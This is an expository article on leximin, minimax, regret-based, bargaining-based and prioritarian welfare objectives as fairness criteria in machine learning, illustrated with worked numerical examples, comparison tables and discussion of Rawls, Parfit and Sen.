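# Leximin, minimax and social-welfare objectives as fairness constraints in machine learning

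## What it means for a learning system to favour the worst-off

In machine learning, a program adjusts a model, a rule that turns inputs into predictions, until the predictions fit a set of examples. Lenders, hospitals, courts and advertisers use such models in decisions about people. "Fit" usually means a low average error, but a model that meets this standard may still serve some people badly, particularly those who are rare in the examples. One family of methods replaces the average with an objective that gives extra weight, or absolute priority, to the people the model serves worst. The idea comes from moral philosophy and welfare economics, which had long debated how to weigh a gain to the badly off against a larger gain to somebody else.

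### Ordinary training and group risk

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), uses a loss function L to penalise each wrong prediction, commonly by the squared distance between the prediction and the true value. Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and true values yᵢ, the program searches a class of models for the model h with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Group risk is the same average taken over only one group's members. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, compute it for each group and then look at the largest. When the groups do not overlap, the population average is the sum of the group risks weighted by group size: p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … , where pₖ is group k's share of the examples and Rₖ its risk. If a group has 1% of the examples, halving its risk from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the average by 0.004, about the same as lowering everyone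 else's risk by 0.004.

A small example shows how minimising average risk can conflict with favouring the worst-off. Suppose 90% of people have the true value 0 and 10% have the true value 1, and the model cannot tell them apart, so it must predict the same number t for everyone. Under squared loss, the majority's risk is t² and the minority's is (1 − t)². The average, 0.9t² + 0.1(1 − t)², is lowest at t = 0.1, where the majority's risk is 0.01 and the minority's is 0.81. At that point, a small increase in t would help each minority member nine times as much as it would hurt each majority member, but the majority is nine times as large, so the effects cancel and training stops.

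The minimax objective minimises the highest group risk. Here the minimum is at t = 0.5, where both groups have a risk of 0.25. The minority gains a great deal, the majority loses a fair amount, and the average risk across the population rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

The conflict would disappear if the model had group membership as an input, since it could then predict 0 for some groups and 1 for others. Diana and colleagues point out that this is often not an option. In credit and insurance, the law can forbid using protected attributes as inputs, and training a separate model for each group only works if the groups don't overlap.

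### The sum, the minimum and what lies between

In *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture published in 1995, the philosopher Derek Parfit borrows a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The parent can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit gives rough numbers for how well off each child would be. In the city, the healthy child would be at 20 and the disabled child at 10. In the suburb, they would be at 25 and 9. Each unit is meant to be an equal benefit whoever receives it, so the numbers measure how well the children's lives go, not money.

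On the utilitarian view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of benefits. The suburb is better, with a total of 34 against 30, regardless of which child gets the larger share. Ordinary training follows this rule if each person's benefit is the negative of their loss, because minimising the average loss over a fixed number of people also maximises the sum of benefits. However, a loss function may not measure what a prediction is worth to the person concerned.

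Maximin ranks outcomes only by the lowest benefit anyone receives. When outcomes are measured as losses, the same rule is called minimax. Maximin favours the city, where the lowest benefit is 10, over the suburb, where it is 9, and would still do so if the suburb gave the healthy child 2,500 instead of 25. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gave the idea its best-known political form, the difference principle. It holds that inequalities in income, wealth and similar social goods are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. The principle applies to a society's basic institutions, and only after those have secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. A rule about squared errors is quite different, and it is disputed whether a training objective should be called Rawlsian.

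Leximin breaks ties that maximin leaves. Maximin treats two outcomes as tied whenever their lowest benefits are equal, even if everyone else is far better off in one of them. Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), proposed breaking such ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) defines this recursively for group errors. The procedure finds γ₁, the lowest value that the highest group error can take, and keeps only the models that reach it. Among those, it finds γ₂, the lowest possible second-highest error, and again keeps only the models that reach it, continuing down to the lowest group error. For example, minimax leaves a model with group errors of 30%, 20% and 15% tied with one whose errors are 30%, 25% and 5%. Leximin selects the first because its second-highest error is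 lower, although the second has the lower average across the three groups. In the example with the single number t, leximin selects the same model as minimax, because only t = 0.5 reaches the minimax value.

Prioritarianism, which Parfit called the Priority View, is the position that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, without the absolute priority of maximin. It ranks outcomes by a sum w(b₁) + w(b₂) + … in which w rises with a person's benefit b, but ever more slowly. The choice of w can change which option is best. If w is the square root, Nagel's parent should choose the suburb (8.00 against 7.63). If w is −1/b, which gives more priority to the worse off, the parent should choose the city, though only narrowly (−0.150 against −0.151). *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) uses a family of such functions and notes that leximin is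 its limit as the priority grows without bound. It also gives an example in which one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Maximin favours the first model because its worst-off person has 0.02 more, even though the other four people would each gain between 0.1 and 0.5 under the second. A square-root sum favours the second model by a comfortable margin.

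The 90/10 example has the same middle ground. If each person contributes the square of their group's risk to the objective, large risks count disproportionately and the best prediction is about t = 0.32.

| Rule | t | Majority risk | Minority risk | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (sum) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Prioritarian (squared risks) | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
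| Minimax | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Equal errors and levelling down

Much of the work on fairness in machine learning aims instead to make groups' results equal. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) describes the usual formulation as high predictive performance under a limit on some gap between groups, such as the difference in their accuracy. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) lists the common versions, the simplest of which is equal error rates. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate (the share of real positives that the model catches) and the same false positive rate, while equal opportunity requires only the same true positive rate.

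A gap compares groups with each other but does not measure how well any of them fares. This does no harm in the 90/10 example, because t = 0.5 is both the minimax answer and the only one with equal risks. But if half of the minority instead had the true value −1 and half had the true value 3, their mean would still be 1, and no single prediction could bring the minority's risk below 4.

| Model | t | Majority risk | Minority risk | Population average |
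|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.81 | 0.49 |
| Minimax | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.30 |
| Equal risks | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

To equalise the risks, the model has to overshoot the minority's mean until the majority's error rises to match the minority's. Both groups end up worse off than under either alternative. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. The equal-risk model is also Pareto-dominated, since another model leaves no group worse off and at least one better off.

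Minimax cannot do worse than equality in this way. If every group has error g under an equal-error model, the highest group error under the minimax model is at most g, so no group does worse. Diana and colleagues conclude that one could build the best equal-error model by taking a minimax model and deliberately raising the errors of the groups that do better than the worst. A different objection to minimax is that it can greatly harm one group to benefit another. In the table's middle row, the majority's risk rises from 0.01 to 1 so that the minority's can fall by 0.81.

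Parfit used levelling down to object to egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, a disaster that drags the fortunate down to everyone else's level is in one way an improvement, though it is better for nobody. Egalitarians can reply that the disaster is still worse overall, but Parfit (2012) thinks this misses the point, because it is implausible that the disaster is better in any way. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection, because it assumes that nothing is better in any respect unless it is better for someone. That assumption also conflicts with other common ideals, such as the idea that the wicked should not fare better than the good. Prioritarians avoid the problem because they think what matters is how badly off a person is, which other people's losses do not change.

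*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness measures in current use produce levelling down by default. In one of its examples, a hospital could close a gap in cancer detection rates by missing more tumours among the patients it serves better. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a similar case in court, where relabelling some low-risk defendants as high-risk narrows a gap without helping the disadvantaged group.

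In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Every method lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. They argue that a large neural network fits its training images almost perfectly, so the groups' training errors are already equal at nearly zero. The gap appears only on new images, and a method that uses only the training images can still narrow it by making predictions worse for everyone. When they instead generated extra training images for the worst-served group, that group's accuracy rose slightly, from 85.68% to 85.93%. The gap in true positive rates widened from 23.18 to 25.00 points, so the result was worse by a parity measure.

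More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, with a qualification. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran fairness methods on four prediction tasks built from US census surveys. Setting separate decision thresholds for each group to equalise odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight, fell by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. However, accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary training in only 1.7% of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a gap, so an auditor with that tolerance would have rejected nearly all of these models.

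Levelling down also occurs in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers certain advertisements to meet agreed fairness metrics, which did not rule out levelling down. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system improved those metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

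### Objective or constraint

A fairness ideal can enter training as an objective or as a constraint. As an objective, it replaces average loss, so training minimises the highest group risk regardless of the average. The alternative is to keep average loss as the objective and use the ideal to restrict which models are allowed. Diana and colleagues give both forms for minimax. Their constrained problem minimises the population's average loss while ensuring that no group's risk exceeds a limit γ.

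In the original 90/10 example, a limit of 0.81 or more changes nothing, since ordinary training already meets it. A limit of 0.36 gives t = 0.4 and an average loss of 0.18. A limit of 0.25 gives the minimax answer, and no model can meet a lower limit. Moving from 0.25 to 0.36 raises the minority's loss by 0.11 and lowers the population average by 0.07. Some people would accept that trade, but the pure minimax objective rules it out. When several models reach the same minimax value, the constraint form selects the one with the lowest average loss.

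A constraint can instead prevent each group from ending up worse off than a baseline set for it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining such baselines with equality between groups, which makes levelling down impossible. But the baselines can be too strict. If each group's baseline is its risk under ordinary training, t = 0.1 is the only prediction allowed in the 90/10 example, because any other prediction makes one of the groups worse off.

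Heidari and colleagues minimise loss while keeping welfare, the average of bᵅ across individuals, at or above a floor τ. Here b is a person's benefit, and α is between 0 and 1 so that gains to the worse-off count for more. In one version, b is the prediction minus the true value plus 1, which suits cases like salaries, where people prefer a higher number. Perfect predictions then give everyone a benefit of 1, so average welfare is also 1. In the 90/10 example with α = 0.5, a floor of 1 raises t only from 0.1 to about 0.14 and leaves the minority with a squared-error risk of 0.73. The majority, whose true value is 0, benefits from every increase in t, and its gains account for most of the increase in average welfare needed to reach the floor.

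## Choosing what to measure for each group

Squared loss counts a prediction that is too high as an error, whereas the benefit function that Heidari and colleagues use for salaries counts it as a gain. The two measures can therefore give different answers about which group is worse off under a given model, and an objective that favours the worst-off will produce a different model depending on which measure it uses. Sen (1979) raised the same problem for egalitarians in political philosophy in his lecture *Equality of What?*. Two people with equal incomes can lead very unequal lives if one of them is ill, so deciding who is worse off requires first choosing what to compare.

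### Four quantities built from group risk

Most machine-learning work starts from Rₖ(h), the risk of group k under model h, and compares it with one of two reference points. The first, Rₖ*, is the lowest risk that any model in the class could give that group. The second, Rₖ⁰, is the group's risk under a baseline predictor, usually a trivial one such as predicting the overall average for everyone.

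| Quantity | Formula | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Rₖ(h) | Minimise the highest |
| Regret | Rₖ(h) − Rₖ* | Minimise the highest |
| Gain over the baseline | Rₖ⁰ − Rₖ(h) | Maximise the lowest |
| Relative improvement | (Rₖ⁰ − Rₖ(h)) / (Rₖ⁰ − Rₖ*) | Maximise the lowest |

Suppose group A has a baseline risk of 1.0 and a best possible risk of 0.9, and a model gives it 0.95. Group B has a baseline risk of 0.8 and a best possible risk of 0.2, and the same model gives it 0.5. Group A is worse off by risk (0.95 against 0.5) and by gain over baseline (0.05 against 0.30). Group B is worse off by regret, the gap between a group's risk and its best possible risk (0.30 against 0.05). The groups are level by relative improvement, since each gets half of its possible reduction in risk.

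A group's gain and regret always add up to the gap between its baseline risk and its best possible risk, which is 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B. A group with a small gap therefore tends to look badly off when measured by gain and well off when measured by regret.

### Noise that no model can remove

In the 90/10 example, everyone in the minority had the true value 1. Suppose instead that their values have mean 1 and variance σ². With σ² = 1, for instance, half of them could have the value 0 and half the value 2. The model still has to predict one number t for everyone, so the minority's risk becomes (1 − t)² + σ², and the second term doesn't depend on t.

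Ordinary training stays at t = 0.1, because the noise adds the same constant to the average loss of every model. Minimax risk sets the majority's risk, t², equal to the minority's, (1 − t)² + σ², which gives t = (1 + σ²)/2. More noise therefore raises t until it reaches 1, where the minority's risk can fall no further. Minimax regret stays at t = 0.5, because the noise doesn't change the regrets, which are t² for the majority and (1 − t)² for the minority.

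| Noise in the minority | Minimax risk: t | Majority risk | Minority risk | Minimax regret: t | Majority risk | Minority risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

With noise of 1, minimax risk gives every majority member a loss of 1, although nothing can reduce the noise for anybody. Moving t from 0.5 to 1 does lower the minority's risk from 1.25 to 1.00, but it raises each majority member's loss by 0.75. Someone who thinks that people are worse off for being hard to predict, and that the worst-off have absolute priority, should accept that tradeoff. Using regret fits a different view, that a group can only complain about the part of its loss that another model would have avoided.

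However, which losses count as unavoidable depends on the inputs and the class of models. If a lender's records contain little useful information about one group, even the best model for that group predicts poorly, so Rₖ* is high and the group's regret can be close to zero. Better records might halve the group's losses, but low regret gives the lender no reason to collect them.

### Minimax regret

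Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, argued for using regret in a general setting. They consider a model that will be used on one of several possible populations, each a reweighting of the training data. Known groups are a special case. The usual method, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), minimises the highest risk over those populations.

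Their example uses two populations and two candidate predictions, 0.3 and 0.6, under squared loss. In the first population, the true value is always 0.1. In the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the best possible prediction is 0.5, which still has a risk of 0.25.

| Prediction | Risk, first population | Risk, second population | Highest risk | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
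| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6. It saves the noisy population 0.03 and costs the predictable one 0.21.

The same paper gives an example in which using raw risk arguably leads to a better choice. Three models have risks of 0, 0.5 and just over 0.5 in one population and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in the other. Minimax regret selects the second model and minimax risk the third. The third is almost as good as the second in the first population and far better in the other, but its regret in the first population is slightly above 0.5, while the second model's maximum regret is 0.5. A single model that performs very well in one population can change the minimax regret choice in this way, even if nobody would deploy that model because it fails the other population.

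With limited data, regret has a statistical advantage over raw loss. Agarwal and Zhang prove that the model their method learns from a sample has a worst-case regret close to the best achievable. For known groups, their bound implies a shortfall that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples in the smallest group. Under squared loss, and with a convex class of models (one that contains every weighted average of its members), the sampling error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number itself. Even then, DRO's worst-case risk can converge at the slower rate, because raw losses vary more from sample to sample than differences between two models' losses do. A scaled version of the method divides each regret by a measure of its estimate's uncertainty, so that a sparsely sampled group does not loosen the guarantee for the others.

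Training starts with one ordinary run per group to estimate each Rₖ*. The algorithm then repeatedly fits a model to weighted data and raises each group's weight according to its regret. The final predictor is a random mixture of the models from all rounds.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) treats the observed groups as a sample and seeks low regret on groups outside the data as well. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies least-squares regression where an adversary may shift the whole data distribution by a limited distance. For vanishingly small shifts, DRO and many simpler methods reach the best possible rate. For shifts of a fixed size, DRO's regret can exceed the best possible regret by a factor that grows with the dimension of the problem, while minimax regret attains the optimal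 rate. This result does not involve groups, but it confirms that low worst-case risk does not ensure low regret.

### Groups as bargainers

Regret removes noise, but it still treats a unit of loss as equally important in every group. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) question this in *Maximin Relative Improvement* by treating the choice of a shared model as a bargaining problem. In such a problem, players choose among outcomes they can only reach together, and each gets a fixed payoff if they fail to agree. Here the players are the groups, a group's utility is its negative risk, and the baseline predictor determines the fallback payoffs, known as the disagreement point. A group's ideal point is the utility it would get from the model that suits it best. Each of the four objectives then matches a known solution from bargaining theory.

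| Objective | Bargaining solution | Same answer if a constant is added to one group's losses | Same answer if one group's losses are multiplied by a constant | No group falls below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax risk | Rawlsian | No | No | No |
| Minimax regret | Equal loss | Yes | No | No |
| Maximin gain | Egalitarian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes |

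The last column assumes that the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero, so the model with the highest minimum relative improvement cannot leave any group below zero. The same argument works for gain.

For two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies four axioms together:

- Pareto optimality: no other model helps one group without hurting the other.
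- Symmetry: groups in identical positions get identical results.
- Scale invariance: rescaling or shifting one group's losses leaves the choice unchanged.
- Individual monotonicity: if new models extend what one group can get while the other's range of possible results stays the same, the first group does not lose.

The other three objectives guarantee only a weaker form of Pareto optimality, which excludes a model only when another is better for every group. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, satisfies the first three axioms but not the fourth. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so removing unchosen models never changes the choice. With more than two groups, no solution can satisfy all four axioms, so Han and colleagues use a leximin version with modified symmetry and monotonicity axioms.

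Under the relative criterion, adding a model can leave a group worse off, so Han and colleagues overstate monotonicity when they gloss it as the guarantee that more options help every group. Suppose the best model gives groups A and B a gain of 1 each, and neither could get more. Somebody then invents a model that gives A a gain of 2 and B nothing. A's ideal, the most it could gain from any model, has doubled, so the original model now delivers only half of it. Randomly using the new model a third of the time gives both groups two thirds of their ideal, and the relative criterion ranks this mixture above the original model. B's gain drops from 1 to 0.67 because A's ideal rose. Maximin gain would have kept the original model. Han and colleagues do record this difference in their comparison of axioms, under the name of strong monotonicity.

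### Predicting income from age in North Dakota

The main example in Han and colleagues uses the 2018 American Community Survey to predict the logarithm of full-time workers' income. In North Dakota, with age as the only input, non-white workers have about ten times as much to gain over the baseline as white workers. Minimax regret gives white workers a relative improvement of −74% and non-white workers 82%. The negative figure means that the baseline, which predicts the same average for everyone, would have served white workers better. Maximin relative improvement gives both groups 57%.

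For every unit that white workers can gain, non-white workers can gain about 10. On that scale, minimax regret leaves white workers 1.74 units short of their best and non-white workers 1.8. The relative criterion gives each group 57% of its possible gain, which leaves them 0.43 and 4.3 units short. Compared with minimax regret, white workers are about 1.3 units better off and non-white workers about 2.5 units worse off. Whether that is fairer depends on whether a group has a claim to a share of its own potential gain, however small. Maximin gain errs in the opposite direction from minimax regret, because equal absolute gains would give white workers nearly all the benefit that age can offer them while serving non-white workers poorly.

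Other cases follow the same pattern. When education predicts income in North Dakota, minimax regret gives women 58% of their achievable improvement and men −28%. When age predicts income in Hawaii, it gives white workers 78% and non-white workers 24%, so the relative criterion would favour the non-white group.

Han and colleagues also measured how often the groups' potential gains differ this much. They tested four inputs one at a time in each of the 50 states, dividing workers first by race and then by sex. One group had more than twice the other's potential in 91 of the 200 cases by race but in only 13 of the 200 by sex. Gaps this large between racial groups were most common when the input was whether a worker is the household's reference person, occurring in 43 of 50 states. With all four inputs together, the imbalance in California shrank to ratios of 1.22 by sex and 1.14 by race, but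 in North Dakota white workers still had only about a third of non-white workers' potential.

These counts are the most informative part of the experiment. The relative criterion equalised the groups' shares in all six cases examined closely, but with two groups it does so by construction, and Han and colleagues picked the three states for their imbalance. The error in a relative improvement also grows as the smallest group potential shrinks, because that potential is the denominator. A group for which the inputs predict almost nothing can therefore determine which model is chosen, even though its ratio is badly estimated.

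### Choosing the baseline

Gain and relative improvement also depend on the baseline. In the 90/10 example, suppose an older rule had predicted 2 for everyone. Maximin relative improvement then gives t = 0.67, where both groups receive 89% of their achievable gain. If the older rule had predicted −1 for the same people, maximin relative improvement would give t = 0.33. The same change in baseline moves the maximin gain solution further, from t = 1 to t = 0.

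Han and colleagues accept this dependence as part of the approach, since changing the baseline changes the bargaining problem. They recommend choosing an easily interpreted baseline in advance. In regression, this is the overall mean. Under squared loss, relative improvement is then the shared model's R² for the group (the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains) divided by the R² of the group's own best model. The baseline can also be a deployed model that uses fewer inputs. They advise against using a model from ordinary training, because it already reflects a compromise between the groups.

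The advice fails when the model has no useful inputs. In the 90/10 example, the overall mean is 0.1, which is also what ordinary training predicts. Using it as the baseline rules out every other t, so both objectives give t = 0.1. Bargaining requires at least one model that improves on the baseline for every group.

Another possible fallback is what each group would get without the others. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* uses this fallback for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly tries options with unknown payoffs. Experimenting can lower a group's payoff, but groups can share what they learn from it. A group's utility is the reduction in its regret, the payoff lost by not always choosing the best option, compared with learning on its own. The Nash solution divides these reductions among the groups.

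### What a comparison between groups assumes

Economists have long argued over whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's. Social choice theory, which studies rules for collective decisions, traditionally avoided the issue by using only each person's own ranking of the options. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award in economics, this also made it impossible to say anything worthwhile about inequality. Sen showed that the available collective rules depend on which comparisons one allows. Maximising a sum requires comparing changes in welfare, to tell whether one person gains more than another loses. Maximin requires comparing levels of welfare, to tell who is worse off.

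The machine-learning objectives differ in similar ways. Minimax risk compares levels of loss, so a constant amount of noise in one group changes its result. Regret and gain compare changes in loss, so the constant cancels, but doubling one group's losses would still affect the result. Relative improvement is unaffected by either, but it assumes that achieving half of one group's potential improvement matters as much as achieving half of another's. This is also a moral assumption, and the axioms do not establish it.

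These assumptions are easy to miss when every group's loss is in the same units. An error of 0.1 in log income is about 10% of income for anyone, but 10% may matter much more to a poor worker than to a rich one. Roberts (2006) argues that even when welfare levels and changes are both comparable, the feasible rules cannot account for a range of distributional issues.

### When an accurate prediction is no benefit

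Using any of the four quantities above assumes that a person is better off when the model's prediction error is lower. But when a lender refuses a loan because it correctly predicts that the applicant would default, the applicant has an accurate prediction and no loan. Similarly, a defendant whom an accurate model would label high-risk may well prefer an inaccurate prediction. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) shows that people's welfare can rise with a model's accuracy, fall with it, or have no definite relation to it, depending on their preferences.

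A benefit function makes the choice explicit by assigning a value to each combination of prediction and true outcome. A yes/no decision has four such combinations: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) gives three sets of values, which the table below applies to 100 invented loan applicants from each of two groups.

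| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Benefit: correct decision | Benefit: approval | Benefit: decision relative to desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positive) | 70 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approved, would default (false positive) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refused, would default (true negative) | 15 | 68 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refused, would repay (false negative) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
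| **Average for group A** | | | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| **Average for group B** | | | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

If correct decisions are the benefit, group A is worse off and a maximin objective would prioritize it. If approval is the benefit, group B is much worse off. Group B is also worse off under the last set of values, but only slightly.

That last set treats an undeserved loan as the best outcome, which is debatable. If that loan counts as −1 instead of 2, because the applicant can't afford it, the averages become 0.80 and 0.86 and group A is the worst-off again. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, a 2023 paper that applies Rawls's difference principle to lending, reports simulations in which false positives had the greatest effect on both applicants' welfare and banks' profits. It therefore recommends starting with a measure that keeps false positives low. According to the same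 paper, it is harder to rank the two errors in medicine, because a false positive can lead to drastic treatment and a false negative can leave a disease untreated.

Heidari and colleagues show that a linear formula can express every such assignment. For a person with true value y (0 or 1) and prediction ŷ (0 or 1), the benefit is c_y·ŷ + d_y, where d_y is what a refusal is worth to that person and c_y is what approval adds. With more than two possible predictions, a linear formula cannot express every set of values. Their framework also lets the benefit depend on other facts about the person, so a refusal could be scored as worse for an applicant with no savings.

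The person's benefit also differs from the decision-maker's. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that any decision cut-off depends on how the decision-maker values the four outcomes. A lender who earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default and gets nothing from a refusal should approve applicants whose chance of repaying exceeds 80%. Under the last set of values in the table, approval adds 1 to every applicant's benefit, whether or not they would repay, so an objective that counted only this benefit would approve everyone. Heidari and colleagues avoid this by keeping predictive loss as the objective and using welfare as a floor.

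## Choosing a welfare function between the average and the minimum

A welfare function combines everyone's benefits into one score. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, maximin ranks model A, which gives five people benefits of 0.8 each, above model D, which gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Most people would probably pick D, but a designer who agrees must still decide how much weight to give the worst-off.

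### The main families

The most common family is the power mean. For n benefits and an exponent p, it is

W = ((b₁ᵖ + b₂ᵖ + … + bₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the power mean is the average. Lowering p moves it towards the lowest benefit, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit is the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's benefits (the Nash product). Economists also use these functions to describe a person with constant relative risk aversion, whose willingness to gamble a given share of their wealth doesn't depend on how wealthy they are. Heidari and colleagues' average of bᵅ ranks outcomes in the same order as the power mean with p = α.

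The notation and range of p vary between papers. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when generative AI tools should ask users for more information, uses a parameter equal to 1 − p, so 0 gives the utilitarian sum, 1 the Nash product and infinity maximin. *Optimal Voting* (2026) lets p extend to plus infinity, where only the best-off voter counts, but includes that extreme mainly to represent unfairness.

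The exponent p sets the rate at which the welfare function trades one person's gain against another's. A small gain to one person counts 2^(1−p) times as much as the same gain to someone who already has twice the benefit. This factor is about 1.4 for the square root (p = 1/2), 2 for the Nash product (p = 0) and 4 for p = −1.

Exponential tilting works on losses and looks at differences instead of proportions. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, minimises

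(1/λ) · ln((e^(λℓ₁) + … + e^(λℓₙ)) / n),

where ℓ is each person's loss. This approaches the average loss as λ goes to 0 and the highest loss as λ goes to infinity. In training, each example gets a weight proportional to e^(λℓ), so with λ = 1 a person whose loss is one unit higher counts 2.7 times as much.

Other functions weight people by rank. The generalised Gini function sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and adds them up with weights that decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off. Two simple versions are the average over the worst-off fraction q (called conditional value at risk when applied to losses) and a mixture of the average and the minimum. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the generalised Gini function to sequences of decisions.

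The last column of the table shows where each family switches from D to A. For tilting, each person's loss is the negative of their benefit.

| Family | Parameter | Average | Minimum | A beats D when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean | Exponent p | p = 1 | p → −∞ | p is below about −64 |
| Nash product | None (p = 0) | – | – | Never |
| Exponential tilting | λ | λ → 0 | λ → ∞ | λ is above about 80 |
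| Generalised Gini | Weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … | All equal | w₁ = 1, the rest 0 | Most of the weight is on the lowest benefit |
| Worst-off fraction | q | q = 1 | q ≤ 1/n | q is below 0.24 |
| Average–minimum mixture | Weight ρ on the minimum | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ is above 0.91 |

With a square-root utility, D scores higher, at 0.996 against 0.894. At p = −10, a small gain to one person counts about 2,000 times as much as the same gain to someone with twice the benefit, yet D still has the higher power mean, 0.88 against 0.80. The ranking switches where the average of (b/0.8)ᵖ under D equals 1. Only the worst-off person's term matters at such exponents, so the condition is roughly 0.975ᵖ = 5, which gives p = −63.6. At that exponent, a gain to the person with half the benefit counts about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as much.

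The gap also grows with the population. If one person in a million dropped from 0.8 to 0.78 and everybody else gained at least 0.1, the exponent would have to fall to about −546 before the change lowered the power mean. A prioritarian can therefore give the worst-off enormous weight and still disagree with maximin in such cases.

The rank-based families give the same result as maximin at much less extreme settings, and averaging over the worst-off fifth is enough. Whether the preference for A looks fanatical therefore depends partly on the family, and the choice of family needs its own justification.

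### What the axioms rule out

Heidari and colleagues list five conditions from welfare economics.

- Monotonicity: if everyone is better off, welfare is higher. This excludes scoring a model only by how equal its benefits are, since 0.5 each and 0.8 each are equally equal. A stricter version, in which a gain to any single person must raise welfare, also excludes maximin.
- Symmetry: swapping two people's benefits changes nothing. A lender cannot count its oldest customers for more, and nobody can give a historically disadvantaged group extra weight for that reason alone.
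- Independence of unconcerned people: someone whose benefit is the same under both options cannot affect which option ranks higher. This excludes the rank-based functions, unless all the weights are equal.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number changes no ranking. This excludes exponential tilting.
- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, by less than half the gap between them, raises welfare. This excludes every exponent of 1 or more.

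A numerical example illustrates the third condition. Suppose a Gini function gives three people weights of 3, 2 and 1, starting from the lowest benefit. Two of them would get 2 and 12 under one option and 5 and 7 under another, while the third gets the same under both. If the third person's benefit is 1, the more equal option scores higher, by 20 to 19. If it is 20, the less equal option scores higher, by 50 to 49. The third person's benefit determines which option is chosen, even though the choice doesn't affect that person, because it changes the other two people's ranks. Someone who thinks relative position matters may accept this, but it is awkward for a prioritarian.

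A continuous function that meets the first three conditions must rank outcomes by a sum w(b₁) + w(b₂) + …, which is the prioritarian form when w flattens as b rises. Adding independence of common scale leaves only the power family. Continuity excludes leximin, which ranks benefits of 1 and 5 above 1 and 4 but reverses that ranking if the 1 in the first pair drops even slightly.

The plain sum and the minimum are borderline cases for the transfer principle. A transfer never changes the sum, and a transfer between two people who are both above the minimum does not change the minimum. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) still counts both as generally acceptable, because they are limits of functions that do reward equalising transfers.

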